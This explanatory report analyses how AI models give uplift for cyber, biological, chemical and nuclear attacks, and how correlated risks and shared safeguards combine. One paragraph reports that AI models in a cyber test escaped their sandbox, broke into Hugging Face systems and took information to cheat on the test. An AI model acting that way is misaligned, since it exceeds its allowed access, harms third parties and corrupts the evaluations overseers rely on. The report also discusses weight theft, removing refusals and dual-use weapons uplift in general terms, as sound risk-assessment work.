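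By May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower," in 3 of 10 attempts. That range focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

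Small gains in reliability compound over a long chain of steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would take a success rate of 96.3% per step, and finishing 6 times in 10 would take 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would double the completion rate. Ten attempts are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and the steps surely differ in difficulty. Still, a model that gets a little better at research in general could become much better at completing whole attacks, if the improvement reaches every step.

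The ranges are easier than many real targets, though. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off a security alert carries no penalty. In the formula, the chance of getting in and the chance of going unnoticed are therefore both 1. If each were 0.3 instead, a 60% success rate would fall to about 5%, so AISI can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. But the tests may also understate what the model can do, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and performance was still improving at the cap.

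In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber tests had escaped the isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, moved across systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. So models can sometimes get into a live network without being given access, but one break-in is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

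To cause mass harm, such as deaths or severe economic damage, an attacker who has broken into a computer system still has to reach something people depend on and keep it out of action. Whether that works depends on backups, manual controls and repair crews.

### Biology

Biological work is partly digital and partly physical, and researchers have measured uplift in both parts using models from the same period. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested the digital part in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave eight sets of computer-based tasks to 57 biology novices, 47 of whom had a science background, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to large language models (LLMs) were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with LLMs also outperformed experts on three of the four task sets with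 expert scores.

Novices failed to use much of the models' ability. On one test of virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28% and experts without it 22%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026). Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on other tasks. Someone who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may be better off copying the model's answer than editing it.

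Mistakes are harder to recover from in a laboratory. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a novice could use such a model to get an experiment to work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published one researcher's reflections on a trial designed to test this.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them leading models and the internet, and the other 76 only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from a known genetic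 sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, but no instruction in the techniques. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). It also got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

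That interval includes slight harm, no effect and more than a doubling. The trial was designed on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is good evidence against the large effect that people expected, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

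Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of only 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for all three core tasks together. Compounding the figure of 1.4 over the three tasks would give nearly 3. Part of the reason for the gap may be that the same capable people tend to pass every task, so those who reach the later stages are the ones who needed the least help.

The participants' difficulties suggest where the models stopped helping. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner but were about as likely as the others to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Heavier users of the models did no better at growing cells, although the UK institute had noticed the opposite pattern among its own novices.

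Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and everything in it, so the trial couldn't measure whether AI helps people get materials or set up a workplace. Participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. On the other hand, the trial lasted only eight weeks, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, or one that measures uplift for trained biologists.

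Forecasters don't expect a repeat of the study to produce very different results. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and people with strong forecasting records for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After learning that 5.2% did, the respondents predicted 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These predictions could prove too low, because the same people have usually underestimated benchmark scores.

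Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a large laboratory uplift would change the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. If 25% of an AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of an internet group, the median estimate of that risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. By this estimate, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. The stage model would give five times the risk only if every outbreak came from novices like these and nothing else in the chain changed. But the forecasters' definition of a human-caused outbreak included laboratory accidents, and many possible attackers are already skilled.

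### Chemical and nuclear weapons

AI seems able to help with the research stage of chemistry about as much as with that of biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how researchers took a drug-discovery model, set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. AI systems have also planned chemical reactions for legitimate purposes and run them on automated equipment.

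An attacker with a list of molecules still has to turn it into a weapon. A chemical harms only the people it reaches, unlike a virus that can spread from person to person, so causing mass casualties takes a large quantity. The attacker has to get the supplies, handle them safely and work at a scale that other people may notice, and most of these problems have little to do with research.

There is far less public evidence on chemical uplift than on biological uplift. The Amazon study of written plans didn't find material uplift in chemistry, and there seems to be no laboratory trial like the one in biology. CSIS discusses the two fields together and concludes that physical constraints limit both more than they limit cyber operations, but it reports no separate measurement for chemistry.

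Nuclear weapons come closest to the last row of the example. An ordinary person can't get the controlled material or build the facilities, so the chance of passing the remaining stages is practically zero, and a perfect research assistant wouldn't change that. But David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue in a 2025 paper, described by CSIS, that AI may lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists, heavy industry or a civilian nuclear program. It might also make a secret program harder to detect. These are reasoned arguments about what could happen, and nobody has published a measurement of how much a state would gain.

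The Amazon study did not find material uplift in nuclear plans, but its participants had little training. Nuclear uplift matters least for such people, so the result should give a safety team little reassurance.

### Novices, specialists and states

The same model can give very different uplift to different people. The figures below are invented.

| Actor | Research stage, without and with AI | Remaining stages | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
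|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.004 |
| Trained specialist | 0.70, 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.045 |
| State program | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.018 |

Novices get the largest relative uplift and the smallest absolute uplift. Specialists gain less relative to what they could already do, but they can do more with the model's advice. Similarly, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that states may get little relative uplift because they are already so capable, but could turn a modest improvement into something significant. It also singles out insiders, who can get around identity and access checks that would stop an outsider.

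These are chances per attempt, and there are far more novices than states. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) examines whether weak or powerful actors matter more in biology. In its model, most actors are weak and a few are very powerful, and more power means a better chance at each step. An attack that did happen would likely come from a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls, according to the paper's abstract.

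Suppose there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one, all equally likely to attempt an attack, and that a weak actor has a 0.5 chance of completing each step while a strong one has a 0.9 chance. A successful attack is then 3.6 times as likely to come from a strong actor if it takes ten steps, but 5.3 times as likely to come from a weak one if it takes five. An AI system that took over some steps completely could therefore make weak actors the more likely source of a successful attack, even if it offered no help with the other steps.

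*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organization GovAI, estimates the steps in a chain like this for a lone attacker or very small group that makes a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti groups people by training and estimates how many in each group could make the virus, allowing for those the authorities would stop. Righetti then multiplies that number by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would become an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it did.

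For a hypothetical AI system that can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the same calculation shows the share of wet-lab biology PhDs able to make the virus rising from 20% to 40%. Among people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or math, the share rises from 1% to 11%. The increase is larger in percentage points for the PhDs, but there are only about 150,000 of them, compared with about 20 million people in the other group. The system would therefore add about 30,000 PhDs and 2 million bachelor's graduates who could make the virus, before subtracting those the authorities would stop.

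Righetti's estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Part of the increase comes from motive, because Righetti also assumes that capable people outside the PhD group become twice as likely to try. The estimated chance that an attack causes an epidemic stays at about 20%, and the death toll if it does stays at 2.5 million. The 90% interval for the 1% estimate is 0.15% to 13%. Eleven outside reviewers gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% before the increase and 0.6% after it.

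No one has shown that such a system exists. Righetti would consider the laboratory threshold crossed if a randomized trial found that AI enabled another 10% of graduates to make a virus of the required complexity. The trial by Hong and colleagues, which Righetti co-authored, used simpler tasks and showed no sign of a gain that large, though its interval was too wide to rule one out.

Who gains most also depends on the domain. A novice with a capable model may now be able to attack a weakly defended network. In biology the larger worry could be someone with training and laboratory access, and in nuclear technology it is a government. So even if a model's research ability improves equally in all four domains, the uplift may go to different people, and an evaluator who recruits only novices could miss most of it.

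### If the physical constraints weaken

A common reply is that the physical barriers are lower than they look, or soon will be. Much of the debate is about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing a job and can't easily get from a book. According to a critique of the laboratory trial described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people overstate this barrier, and newer models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. That would be an improvement on the mid-2025 models, which often failed to give accurate guidance, but it doesn't show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully.

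The trial partly supports the critique. Growing human cells is supposed to depend on hands-on skill, yet 55.3% of the group without AI managed it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. DNA assembly was much harder, partly because of wrong information from the models. Some of what looks like a physical bottleneck may therefore be a research problem that better models could solve.

Automation might remove more of the manual work. OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make a protein without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, the robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. In six rounds the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost to $422 per gram, from a previous best of $698. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that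 people only had to prepare, load and unload the supplies.

However, people also chose the problem and set the limits of the experiments. The largest improvement came when GPT-5 got internet access and data analysis tools, but the team switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract at the same time, as Buntz (2026) explains in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*. The project shows that a model can direct a lot of routine laboratory work for experts who have a robotic laboratory. A novice without one would have to rent access from a company that can question customers and turn them away.

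If the constraints weaken, earlier gains in research ability become more dangerous. In the second row of the example, AI adds only 0.004 to the chance of success, because the remaining stages have only a 0.01 chance of succeeding. If cheap automation raised that chance to 0.2, the same AI system would add 0.08, twenty times as much. A safety test done before the automation spread, though accurate at the time, would then understate the risk.

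The domains wouldn't all change at the same speed. Robots can replace some manual work in biology and chemistry, but they don't provide controlled nuclear material.

### Help for defenders

Defenders can use the same research ability, and the clearest signs so far are in software. In June 2026, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In April, Anthropic had said selected partners were already using the model to find and fix flaws. The timing suggests that AI caused much of the rise, though some of it could reflect a greater effort to find flaws.

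Once a flaw is disclosed, defenders can usually fix it, but attackers can also read about it and may get to a system before its owner installs the update. In a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software but produced only 11 patches. AI can also help after an attack. CSIS notes that Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

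Developers can give defenders a head start by releasing a model to them first, but that lead may be short. In 2025 open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal cyber evaluations, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI doesn't know whether open models will catch up as quickly with the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A hospital that takes a year to update its software gets little benefit from a lead of a few months.

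Biological defense has the same slow physical stages as biological attack. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic (Hindustan Times, *Silicon meets DNA*, 2026). One of its aims is to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines. A model might shorten the search for a vaccine, but people still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to patients.

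The International Atomic Energy Agency is exploring how machine learning could analyze satellite images and the records it uses to check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material. CSIS warns that commercial AI may advance faster than international monitoring, which usually improves through slower institutional steps.

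## What does correlation do to the total risk?

Whether correlation raises the total risk depends on how the total is measured. Suppose assessors have estimated the chance of a catastrophe in each of the four domains in the coming year. If those four estimates stay fixed, positive dependence between the risks leaves expected harm unchanged, makes at least one catastrophe less likely, and makes several catastrophes more likely.

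### Three measures of joint risk

Expected harm is the average loss over everything that could happen, and averages add up:

E(L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄) = E(L₁) + E(L₂) + E(L₃) + E(L₄)

Each L is the loss in one domain. The equation holds whether or not the losses are correlated. If attacks tend to coincide, the bad years are worse, but there are more quiet years to offset them. Sienicki and Sienicki require that the losses be in the same units, cover the same period and not include the same damage twice.

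The other two measures concern how many catastrophes happen. If p and q are the chances of a catastrophe in two domains, then

P(at least one) = p + q − P(both)

We subtract P(both) because p and q each include the years in which both catastrophes happen. Under independence, P(both) is p × q. Positive dependence makes P(both) larger, so the chance of at least one catastrophe falls.

There are limits to how far dependence can move these figures:

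max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

max(p, q) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p + q)

If two domains each carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe in both is between 0 and 1%, and the chance in at least one is between 1% and 2%. If the risks are independent, these chances are 0.01% and 1.99%. Compared with independence, positive dependence can cut the chance of at least one catastrophe by at most about half, but it can make a double catastrophe up to a hundred times as likely.

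### Four domains with a 1% risk each

In an invented example, each of the four domains has a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year, and every catastrophe does 100 units of harm. In one version the domains are independent.

In another version, nobody is sure how good the AI model is at research. There is a 10% chance that its ability is higher than people believe, which would put the risk in every domain at 9.1%; otherwise it is 0.1%. The average for each domain is still 1% (0.1 × 9.1% + 0.9 × 0.1%). The last column of the table shows an extreme case in which catastrophes happen in all four domains or in none.

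| | Independent | Shared uncertainty about ability | All four or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of catastrophes | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance of at least one | 3.94% | 3.53% | 1% |
| Chance of two or more | 0.059% | 0.44% | 1% |
| Chance of all four | 0.000001% | 0.0007% | 1% |

If the four domains are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.94%. With shared uncertainty, the chance is 31.7% if ability is high and 0.4% if it isn't. Weighting these by the probability of each level of ability gives 3.53%. Shared uncertainty therefore lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe by about a tenth, but makes two or more about seven times as likely.

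The correlation in this example comes entirely from not knowing the model's ability. If tests showed that ability was high, the risk in each domain would be 9.1%, but the risks would no longer be correlated, so the chance of catastrophes in any two given domains would be 9.1% × 9.1%.

Shared uncertainty matters more over a longer period. If nothing changed for ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.4 in both versions. The chance of at least one would be 33% with independent domains but only 13% with shared uncertainty, because most of the expected catastrophes would fall in the tenth of cases where the model is very capable. In reality people would respond to a catastrophe before the ten years were over, so the 13% is mostly useful for showing the direction of the effect.

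An assessor would notice these differences only if the estimates were precise enough. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, for events with little or no historical data. Estimates of 3.94% and 3.53% would fall in the same band. Estimates of 0.059% and 0.44% might not, because they differ by most of an order of magnitude.

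### Four acceptable risks

A company that accepts a 1% risk in each of four independent domains has accepted a 3.94% chance of at least one catastrophe. To keep that chance to 1%, it could allow only about 0.25% per domain. Checking each domain against a 1% limit without combining the risks is therefore a mistake even if the domains are independent. Positive dependence would make this particular mistake slightly smaller.

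The total also depends on how a company divides the domains. If it used the Frontier Model Forum's two headings, CBRN and cyber, and accepted a 1% risk under each, it would accept about 2% in total. If it set separate 1% limits for biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cyber operations, it would accept nearly 4%.

Safeguards give less protection when their failures are correlated, because harm gets through only if all of them fail, and correlation makes that more likely. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safety techniques with perfectly correlated failures provide no more protection than one.

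Another error is to report the most likely risk instead of the average. In the example with uncertain ability, the most likely risk is 0.1% per domain. A team that used that figure for all four domains would expect 0.004 catastrophes a year, when the correct figure is 0.04. This tenfold error would be the same if each domain had its own, unrelated 10% chance of high risk. But with a shared cause, if ability does turn out to be high, the team has underestimated the risk in all four domains at once, by a factor of 91.

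### Correlation within one domain

These calculations take the risk in each domain as given. But correlation can also affect the estimate for a single domain, where it can raise expected harm.

Suppose an attack has four stages that must all succeed, and an assessor doesn't know how good the attacker's AI system is. It is equally likely to be good, giving the attacker a 0.9 chance at each stage, or poor, giving a 0.1 chance. The average chance at each stage is 0.5, and multiplying the four averages gives a success rate of 6.3%. The correct figure is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.1⁴, which is 32.8%, more than five times as high.

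The error comes from estimating each stage on its own. The stage formula still gives the right answer if the assessor accounts for the fact that anyone who has passed the earlier stages probably has the good system. The chances are then 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90, which multiply to 32.8%.

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. The paper points out that an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. This correlation between stages of an attack is a stronger reason to worry about general research ability than anything in the four-domain table, because an ability that helps at every stage can raise the probability in each domain before anyone combines the domains.

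The size of the error depends on the invented figures. Multiplying the averages is correct if the AI system helps at only one stage and the attacker's chances at the other stages don't depend on the system. That may be closer to the truth for nuclear weapons, where controlled material is the main obstacle, than for cyber operations.

### Harms that make each other worse

Expected harm is the sum of the separate losses only if each loss stays the same when others happen. Two catastrophes at the same time could do more damage than the same two years apart. For example, if an epidemic has filled the hospitals, people injured in a chemical attack may not get a bed. If a cyberattack has cut communications, emergency crews may not know where to go. This can happen even if neither catastrophe causes the other.

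Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that assessors should estimate each domain's losses within the whole interacting system, and not carry them over from scenarios that treat the domain in isolation. For pairs of catastrophes, we can write

expected harm = sum of the separate expected losses + sum over all pairs of P(both) × extra loss

The four domains form six pairs. In the example, the chance of catastrophes in both domains of any given pair is 0.01% if they're independent and 0.083% with shared uncertainty about ability.

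If each pair of catastrophes adds 100 units of extra harm, two catastrophes do as much harm as three separate ones. Expected harm is then 4.06 units a year if the domains are independent and 4.50 if they share uncertainty. Correlation makes a big difference only when the extra harm is much larger. If each pair adds 1,000 units, two catastrophes do as much harm as twelve separate ones, and expected harm is 4.6 units a year for independent domains and 9.0 with shared uncertainty.

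These figures assume that two catastrophes in the same year always strain the same services. If the events came at random times and hospitals recovered within a month, only about 16% of pairs would overlap. Far more would overlap if one event were a year-long epidemic, and an attacker who wanted to overwhelm hospitals could time both attacks for the same day.

Losses can also overlap, which makes the sum too high. A factory already closed by a power failure can't lose the same week's output again when a chemical leak forces an evacuation. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a combination of manageable disasters as one possible route to a catastrophe, but they don't claim it is more likely than a single very large disaster.

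### Attackers who choose their domain

Suppose a hundred groups want to cause mass harm, and each would have a one-in-10,000 chance a year of succeeding in any one of the four domains. A company's biology team multiplies the two figures and reports a risk of about 1% a year. Its chemistry, nuclear and cyber teams do the same, and the company adds the four results to get 4%.

But if each group can manage only one attack a year, there will be 100 attempts, not 400. The total risk is then about 1%, and the company has counted every attacker four times. This mistake could easily happen in practice. For example, Righetti's estimate for biology depends on the share of capable people who would try to cause an epidemic in a given year. Using the same share for people capable of chemical or cyber attacks would count some people twice, though someone who really could attack in two domains should count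 in both.

The risks in the four domains are also linked because attackers can choose among them. If the hundred groups divide equally, 25 attack in each domain and the risk in each is 0.25%. If a developer then adds safeguards that make biological attacks succeed a tenth as often, and every group stays in its domain, the total risk falls from 1% to about 0.78%. If the 25 biology groups instead move evenly to the other three domains, the total stays at 1%. The risk in each of those domains rises from 0.25% to 0.33%, although the AI model gives no more help there than before.

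The safeguards might still be worth having. If a biological attack would kill a thousand times as many people as an attack in any other domain, moving every attacker from biology to another domain would eliminate nearly all the expected deaths, even if the chance of at least one catastrophe stayed the same.

Real attackers can't switch so freely between domains. They may have years of training in one field, or a cause that makes one kind of target more attractive. A general-purpose AI system probably makes switching easier, because an attacker can ask the same assistant about a new field instead of having to learn it. Novices might switch most quickly, since they have the least training to give up. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how readily attackers would switch between these four domains.

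Most risk models leave out such movement. Jackson and colleagues explain that these models usually describe one likely attack against one set of defenses, while real attackers change tactics as defenses improve. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* gives the example of phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access). An attacker learns from a hundred failed attempts, so a model that treats each attempt as independent, with the same odds, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

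If attackers can find the domain where an AI system helps them most, correlated ability may even reduce the total risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance in each of the four domains that the system is unexpectedly useful. If these chances are independent, there is a 34% chance that the system is unexpectedly useful in at least one domain, which is all an attacker needs. If a common cause makes it unexpectedly useful in all four or none, the chance is 10%. This argument assumes that the attacker knows which domain to pick, which developers often don't know themselves.

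### How insurers combine risks

Insurers have a similar problem with storms, fires and market crashes. A common method starts with a charge for each risk, which is the money an insurer needs to get through a very bad year for that risk alone. The insurer then combines the charges with a correlation matrix, a table that has a correlation for every pair of risks:

total = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × Cᵢ × Cⱼ)

Each C is a charge, and each ρ is the correlation between two risks. Every risk has a correlation of 1 with itself. Four charges of 100 give a total of 200 if the risks are uncorrelated, 316 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 400 if every correlation is 1. When the correlation is 0.5, the four table entries that pair a charge with itself contribute 10,000 each, and the other twelve contribute 5,000 each. The sum is 100,000, and its square root is 316.

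This total is the amount of money an insurer would need in a very bad year, which is different from the three measures of joint risk. Uncorrelated risks are unlikely to have their worst years together, so the insurer can hold less than the full 400. The expected loss is the same in all three cases.

The square-root formula works well for losses that follow a bell curve. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* repeats an earlier warning that correlation describes dependence adequately only for elliptical distributions, the family that includes the bell curve, and only for events of moderate size. Losses from catastrophes meet neither condition, because they are nearly always zero and occasionally enormous.

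In the four-domain example, the square-root formula understates the total risk when the domains share uncertainty about ability. If each domain is scored 1 in years with a catastrophe and 0 in other years, this shared uncertainty produces a correlation of only 0.07 between any two domains. The charge is the loss that would be exceeded in less than one year in 5,000, which is 100 for a single domain. For all four domains, the formula gives 200 if they are uncorrelated and 221 with the correlation of 0.07. The correct total is 200 if the domains are independent but 300 with shared uncertainty, because the chance of three or more catastrophes in a year is then 0.028%, or about one in 3,600. Shared uncertainty therefore raises the correct total by half, but the formula's answer rises by only about a tenth.

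*Asymptotic independence and support detection techniques for heavy-tailed multivariate data* (2019) argues that correlation describes the dependence of rare events poorly. It gives a mathematical example in which an analyst who relies on correlation overestimates an insignificant risk and underestimates a potentially catastrophic one. Ordinary years mostly determine the correlation, and they may reveal little about the worst years.

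### Copulas

A copula is a function that describes how risks vary together, separately from how large each one is. An analyst replaces each loss with its rank, so that 0.99 means a year worse than 99% of years, and the copula gives the probability of each combination of ranks. *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks* (2017) explains that this lets an analyst change the dependence between risks while keeping the estimate for each one.

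This matters most for extreme losses. If U and V are the ranks of two risks, their upper tail dependence is

λ = the limit of P(V > u | U > u) as u approaches 1

If biology has a one-in-100 year, the chance that cyber operations have one too depends on how the analyst models the link between them. With a Gaussian copula, which comes from the bell curve, and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 13%. It falls to about 5% for one-in-1,000 years and keeps shrinking toward zero for rarer ones. A Student-t copula allows more extreme events to coincide. In one common version with the same correlation, the chance never falls below about 25%.

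So two analysts could agree on every domain's risk and on the correlation but still disagree about the worst years. According to *Asymptotics of Sum of Heavy-tailed Risks with Copulas* (2024), tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to occur together, is crucial to the chance of a very large total when the losses are heavy-tailed. Losses are heavy-tailed when extreme ones are much more common than a bell curve would allow, as is plausibly true of deaths from epidemics.

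Choosing the copula is difficult, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* acknowledges. An insurer can compare candidate copulas with records of past claims, but no such records exist for AI-assisted catastrophes. An analyst would need records of the worst years in particular.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes with probabilities attached. The shared-uncertainty example is a very small one, with a node for the model's research ability and arrows from it to each of the four domains. The assessor has to supply nine numbers: the chance that ability is high, and the risk in each domain for high and for low ability. Listing the probability of every combination would take 31 numbers.

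A network also lets the assessor see what new information would change. If a developer's tests establish how capable the model is, the assessor fixes that node and the dependence between the domains disappears. A copula fitted to the old correlation would keep that dependence because it doesn't represent the cause. The assessor could also add a node for a group that might attack in two domains, and the dependence created by that group would remain after the tests.

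The method gets harder to use as the diagram grows. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, unless the assessor simplifies. Assessors may also draw the wrong arrows. Jackson and colleagues note that a standard network can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers who respond to safeguards while developers respond to attackers. An analyst could redraw the network for each month or year, but that requires many more estimates.

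Some models of AI catastrophe leave out dependence between kinds of risk. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. Their mathematical model adds up the losses from different kinds of catastrophe and assumes that each kind occurs at its own steady rate. This works for expected losses, but they concede that real attacks may come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new way to break into a system or a model becomes capable enough to help, and that different kinds of risk can be correlated. They think the approach can accommodate this with some changes.

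### Where would the correlations come from?

With four domains, there are six correlations to estimate, one for each pair. If each domain's estimate depends on five uncertain parameters, there are 20 parameters and 190 pairs. Jackson and colleagues warn that modeling the dependence can introduce new numbers so uncertain that they defeat the purpose, which they see as a reason to keep models small.

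Developers already have test scores, but the correlation between models' scores doesn't measure the correlation between catastrophes. Uplift trials would come closer to measuring it. Researchers could run the same kind of trial in several domains with several models, and check whether a model that helped more than expected in one domain also did so in another. The published trials cover too few models and domains for that.

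Mass harm from AI-assisted attacks is too rare for anyone to estimate a correlation from incident records. Smaller incidents are more common, but their records often don't show whether AI helped, and public databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record this. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, attacks made without it will also become harder to find for comparison.

The remaining option is to ask experts for the chance of a catastrophe in biology, and then for the chance of one in chemistry if there had been one in biology. If an expert put the risk at 1% in each domain but at 8.3% in chemistry after a catastrophe in biology, the answers would match the shared-uncertainty example. But people aren't used to such questions, and few experts know both AI and even one of these domains well enough to give a useful answer, while hardly anyone knows two of the domains that well.

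Some researchers have used language models to simulate experts, partly because real experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the simulated experts are the same kind of system whose risk they are estimating. Also, if one language model supplied the estimates for all four domains, a general tendency to be too optimistic would affect all of them, and an assessor could mistake that shared error for a correlation between the risks.

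A team without a good estimate of the correlations can try several assumptions and see which results change. If each of four domains has a 1% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is between 1% and 4% however the risks depend on one another, so adding the four risks gives a safe upper limit. The chance of two or more can be anywhere from zero to 2%. If a decision depends on that chance, such as how many hospital beds or emergency teams to keep in reserve, the team has to judge how the domains are connected.

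## Can safeguards and tests fail in several domains at once?

AI companies create some of the links between domains by using the same safeguards and tests across them. If one set of safeguards covers all four domains, a single weakness could let attackers get help in any of them, even if the model's abilities in those domains were unrelated. Engineers use the term common-cause failure when several safeguards fail for the same reason. A fault in how a company tests its models may likewise hide danger in every domain.

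### Protections that cover every domain

A company that offers a model over the internet can protect it in several ways. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Monitoring software scans conversations for signs of misuse. Account checks identify users, so the company can restrict or ban them. The company also guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy can run the model outside the company's control.

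Some safeguards can differ by domain. A company might monitor biology use separately, for example. But the same model has to refuse harmful requests in every subject, and one account gives access to its help in all of them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that the safety failures of general-purpose models may be correlated. A weakness to one type of attack can carry over to many uses, and to other models with a similar design. They also cite evidence that systems that misbehave in one area, by writing insecure code, tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in unrelated areas.

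Theft of the weights is the clearest case of a shared failure. A thief can run the model on other computers, where the company can't monitor its use or ban the thief's account, and can retrain it to stop refusing. The company loses its protections in all four domains at once. A company that publishes its weights gives up the same protections on purpose, though it can test the model first. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that if open models are only slightly behind the best closed ones, dangerous capabilities could spread before anyone has adequate safeguards.

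Other barriers remain because AI companies don't run them. Firms that make DNA to order can screen sequences and customers. Export controls restrict trade in certain chemicals, and inspectors track nuclear material. Software owners can patch their systems even if somebody has stolen a model.

How much the theft matters depends on these outside barriers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's protections stop 90% of attackers from getting help, and that everyone who gets help succeeds unless an outside barrier stops them. The outside barriers stop half of cyber attackers and 99.99% of nuclear ones. An attempt then succeeds 5% of the time in cyber operations and 0.001% of the time in nuclear technology. For someone with a stolen copy, the figures are 50% and 0.01%. Both are ten times as high as before, but the theft has added 45 percentage points in cyber operations and 0.009 in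 nuclear technology. (Only people with the copy, and with computers powerful enough to run it, would get this advantage.)

The outside barriers could also come to depend on the same AI model. If DNA companies used it to screen orders and software firms used it to find flaws, a weakness in that model could affect their defenses too.

### The beta-factor method

Nuclear engineers have studied common-cause failures for half a century. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading this work and trace the first guideline to a 1975 US study of reactor safety. The same year, Karl Fleming described the beta-factor method in a report for the reactor company General Atomic.

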